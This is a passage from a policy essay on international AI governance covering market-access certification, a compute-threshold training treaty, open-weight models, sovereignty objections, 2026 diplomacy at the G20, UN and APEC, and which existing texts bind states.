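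Countries can control access to their AI markets much as they control access to their ports. They could agree that any model sold to their businesses or public bodies must pass the same safety tests, wherever its developer is based, and accept one another's test results. The EU AI Act already applies conditions to foreign providers, but a country with fewer customers could do little alone. Smaller countries could gain some of the EU's leverage by pooling their markets and testers.

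Such an agreement needs no cooperation from the developer's home state, which makes it the easiest of these designs to start. A port can hold a ship until someone repairs it, and the ship that leaves is the one the inspectors saw. But a provider can change a hosted model the day after a test, so inspectors would have to keep testing. Ships can also avoid strict ports if enough buyers elsewhere will accept them, as tankers carrying sanctioned oil have shown.

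### A treaty on large training runs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Treaties of this kind would control the most powerful models before anyone finishes training them. Members could declare their largest computing sites, admit inspectors, and stop or supervise any training run above an agreed size.

Suppose a treaty covers runs above 10^26 FLOP and members must declare every site that could complete one in six months. If an H100 again runs at 40% of its maximum speed, it performs about 6.3 × 10^21 operations in that time:

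- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP per chip = about 16,000 H100s
- 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world ÷ 16,000 = about 980 sites

The estimate of the world's chips dates from 2025, and the total has grown since. At most 980 sites of this size could have existed at that time, and the real number must have been far lower because the largest sites each held many times 16,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, so the number of inspections would be manageable.

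That might change if developers needed two thirds less computing each year for the same ability. After two years, about 1,800 H100s would be enough, and the same stock of chips could fill nearly 9,000 sites. A developer could also split a run among several undeclared sites.

Inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as count them, because a hall full of processors looks the same whether it is used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could compare electricity use with the operator's records and ask to see the training logs, but companies would fear for their trade secrets. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of who owns AI chips, with a unique identifier for each one. This would help inspectors notice missing chips but not find out how the others were being used.

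India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Countries that export nuclear equipment agreed to restrict sales to states without full inspections, but in 2008 they exempted India, which the United States wanted as a partner. Members of an AI treaty might make a similar exception for an ally with a large AI industry.

### After the weights are public

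A national rule may not cover a foreign model because it is offered as a hosted service, because someone has copied its weights, or because its developer has moved the computing offshore. Designs for agreements between states differ most in how they handle hosted services and offshore sites.

| Design | Cost to a state that refuses | Hosted services | Copied weights | Offshore computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
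| Certification of countries | Lost trade in AI products and perhaps lost chips | Strong if large markets join | Can stop open business use, not private copies | Strong against large sites, weak against a single server |
| Lists of non-compliant states | Extra checks by banks, cloud companies and exporters | Moderate | Very weak | Strong against small havens that need foreign banks |
| Inspection at the point of entry | None, but its models face the same tests | Strong | Only where an organisation uses the copy openly | Only if the site sells to members |
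| Training treaty | Lost chips, if suppliers agree | Indirect, through limits on training | Strong before release, none afterwards | Strong against frontier training, none against small hosts |

No agreement between governments can recover weights that people have already downloaded. Certification and inspection can keep an unapproved model out of hospitals and banks, but a criminal in a fully certified country can still run it at home. Listing the developer's country would punish its government for a release without reducing the number of copies. Cooperation after publication can still help police share evidence and software makers distribute fixes.

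A treaty on training could prevent a dangerous model from being built, and a rule on testing before publication could keep its weights private. How well either works depends on which states join. Based on capability lags in early December 2026, an agreement that covered China but not the United States would have delayed open models by only about three more months.

### Objections to global rules

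Many governments do not want an international body to judge their laws. Trager and colleagues would leave licensing and inspection to national regulators, partly so that countries with leading developers do not have to reveal their companies' secrets to foreigners. They also want common rules only for shared dangers, with countries free to differ on matters such as privacy. This reduces the loss of sovereignty but does not remove it, since a country that depends on exports could hardly refuse certification if its main customers required it.

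Poorer states object that they may fail an assessment because they lack engineers and inspectors, even if they have no wish to become havens, and then lose access to chips they need. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies on behalf of any state that asks, and that it or another body share safe AI technology. Both proposals would need funding. Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that the UN at least gives every country a chance to shape the rules, unlike a small club that writes them first and admits others later.

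Leading states and companies might also write the standards to suit themselves. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, acknowledge that companies like uniform rules because they reduce costs. They propose a governing board that includes states without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society. A balanced board would help, but powerful members can still escape the consequences of breaking the rules. In 2016 evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the Financial Action Task Force's standard on identifying who owns companies, yet the Task Force has never put the country on its grey list.

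A mistake in an international rule would also be hard to correct. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and postponed parts of it two years later. Treaties usually move more slowly. States adopted a convention on ships' ballast water in 2004, and it did not take effect until 2017. A fixed limit on the computing used to train a model could easily be out of date before it became law. An agreement could let a technical committee change the limit, but governments would then give more power to officials their voters cannot remove.

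### The case for competing national rules

These objections support letting countries try different approaches, and Oweke describes how varied those approaches already are. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and rules for particular sectors. India issued non-binding guidelines in 2025 that build on existing law. Brazil's draft law, based on levels of risk, was before its Chamber of Deputies when Oweke wrote. If one approach fails, other countries can learn from it, and a company whose product is unlawful in one country can still show that the product is useful in another.

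Competition between national rules works well when the country that chooses a rule also bears most of the consequences. If Singapore's voluntary rules lead to poor medical chatbots in Singapore, patients there will complain and the government can change the rules. Competition works badly for hacking tools or pathogens, because the country with the weakest rules may get the investment while other countries suffer much of the harm. Trager and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which governments relax safety rules to help their own companies.

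The sensible compromise is for countries to agree on a few common rules for dangers that cross borders and decide everything else themselves. They could agree to report escaped agents promptly and to test the most capable models before publishing their weights, without agreeing on copyright, privacy or recruitment software. The reporting duty would be easier to adopt first, since it would cost developers little and nobody would have to decide which models are too dangerous.

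### Diplomacy in late 2026

Ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, adopted the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) at a meeting in North Carolina in early September. The principles call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussion. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 members had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

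On 22 September, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that Britain's prime minister was offering his country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and cited dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He proposed methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Carney had met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the day before. According to Canada's official account, they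 agreed to strengthen cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) noted that the account included no mechanism or timetable.

At the APEC summit on 19 November, Xi urged the United States and China to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump said there that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) noted that the published remarks identified no specific rule or new action.

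Xi's appeal would be hard to carry out. An effective agreement on open weights would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, and Xi had praised open source in July. Trump's position leaves some room for narrow cooperation, since his government had just spent months controlling access to particular models. But the certification scheme and the training treaty would both need American support, and he has ruled out anything like them.

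Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
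- The public can trust AI as a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second aim could have helped Australia, which heard about the Medicare breach almost a month after OpenAI discovered it. The fourth is much harder to achieve with open-weight models. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament.

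That order is risky because the G20 works by consensus. The United States can block the compact or weaken it until it requires very little, and Britain would then have neither an agreement nor a law. A British law on testing and reporting would also give other countries something to copy.

### Which texts bind anyone

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and five must do so, including at least three Council of Europe members, before it takes effect.

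The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, members may apply the convention's duties directly or take other suitable measures. Members need not apply the convention to national security activities, and it largely exempts research and development, so it would do little about a laboratory accident or a stolen model. It encourages members to help other states follow its terms and join, but sets no penalty for staying out.

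The UN process includes every country but has created no binding rules so far. Under the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel gathers evidence, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue. Oweke hopes this will lead to agreements on particular subjects and perhaps to enforceable ones, but finds that existing efforts have a narrow scope, exclude some countries or lack any means of enforcement.

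| Text or process | Whom it binds | Treatment of havens or non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm to other states | All states, though they dispute how it applies online | Applies to a haven that knowingly tolerates harmful activity |
| 2001 draft articles | Nobody, except where they restate existing law | None specific to AI |
| Council of Europe convention | Those that ratify it, once it is in force | Encourages members to help outsiders join |
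| G20 Carolina Principles | Nobody | Ask each member to make its own policies |
| Global Digital Compact and Dialogue | Nobody | Open to all UN members |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody; it is still a proposal | Britain's announcement does not mention them |

Only the oldest rule in the table already binds a haven without its signature. A government can use it without waiting for a new treaty by documenting the harm, notifying the host state and asking what that state has done to stop it.
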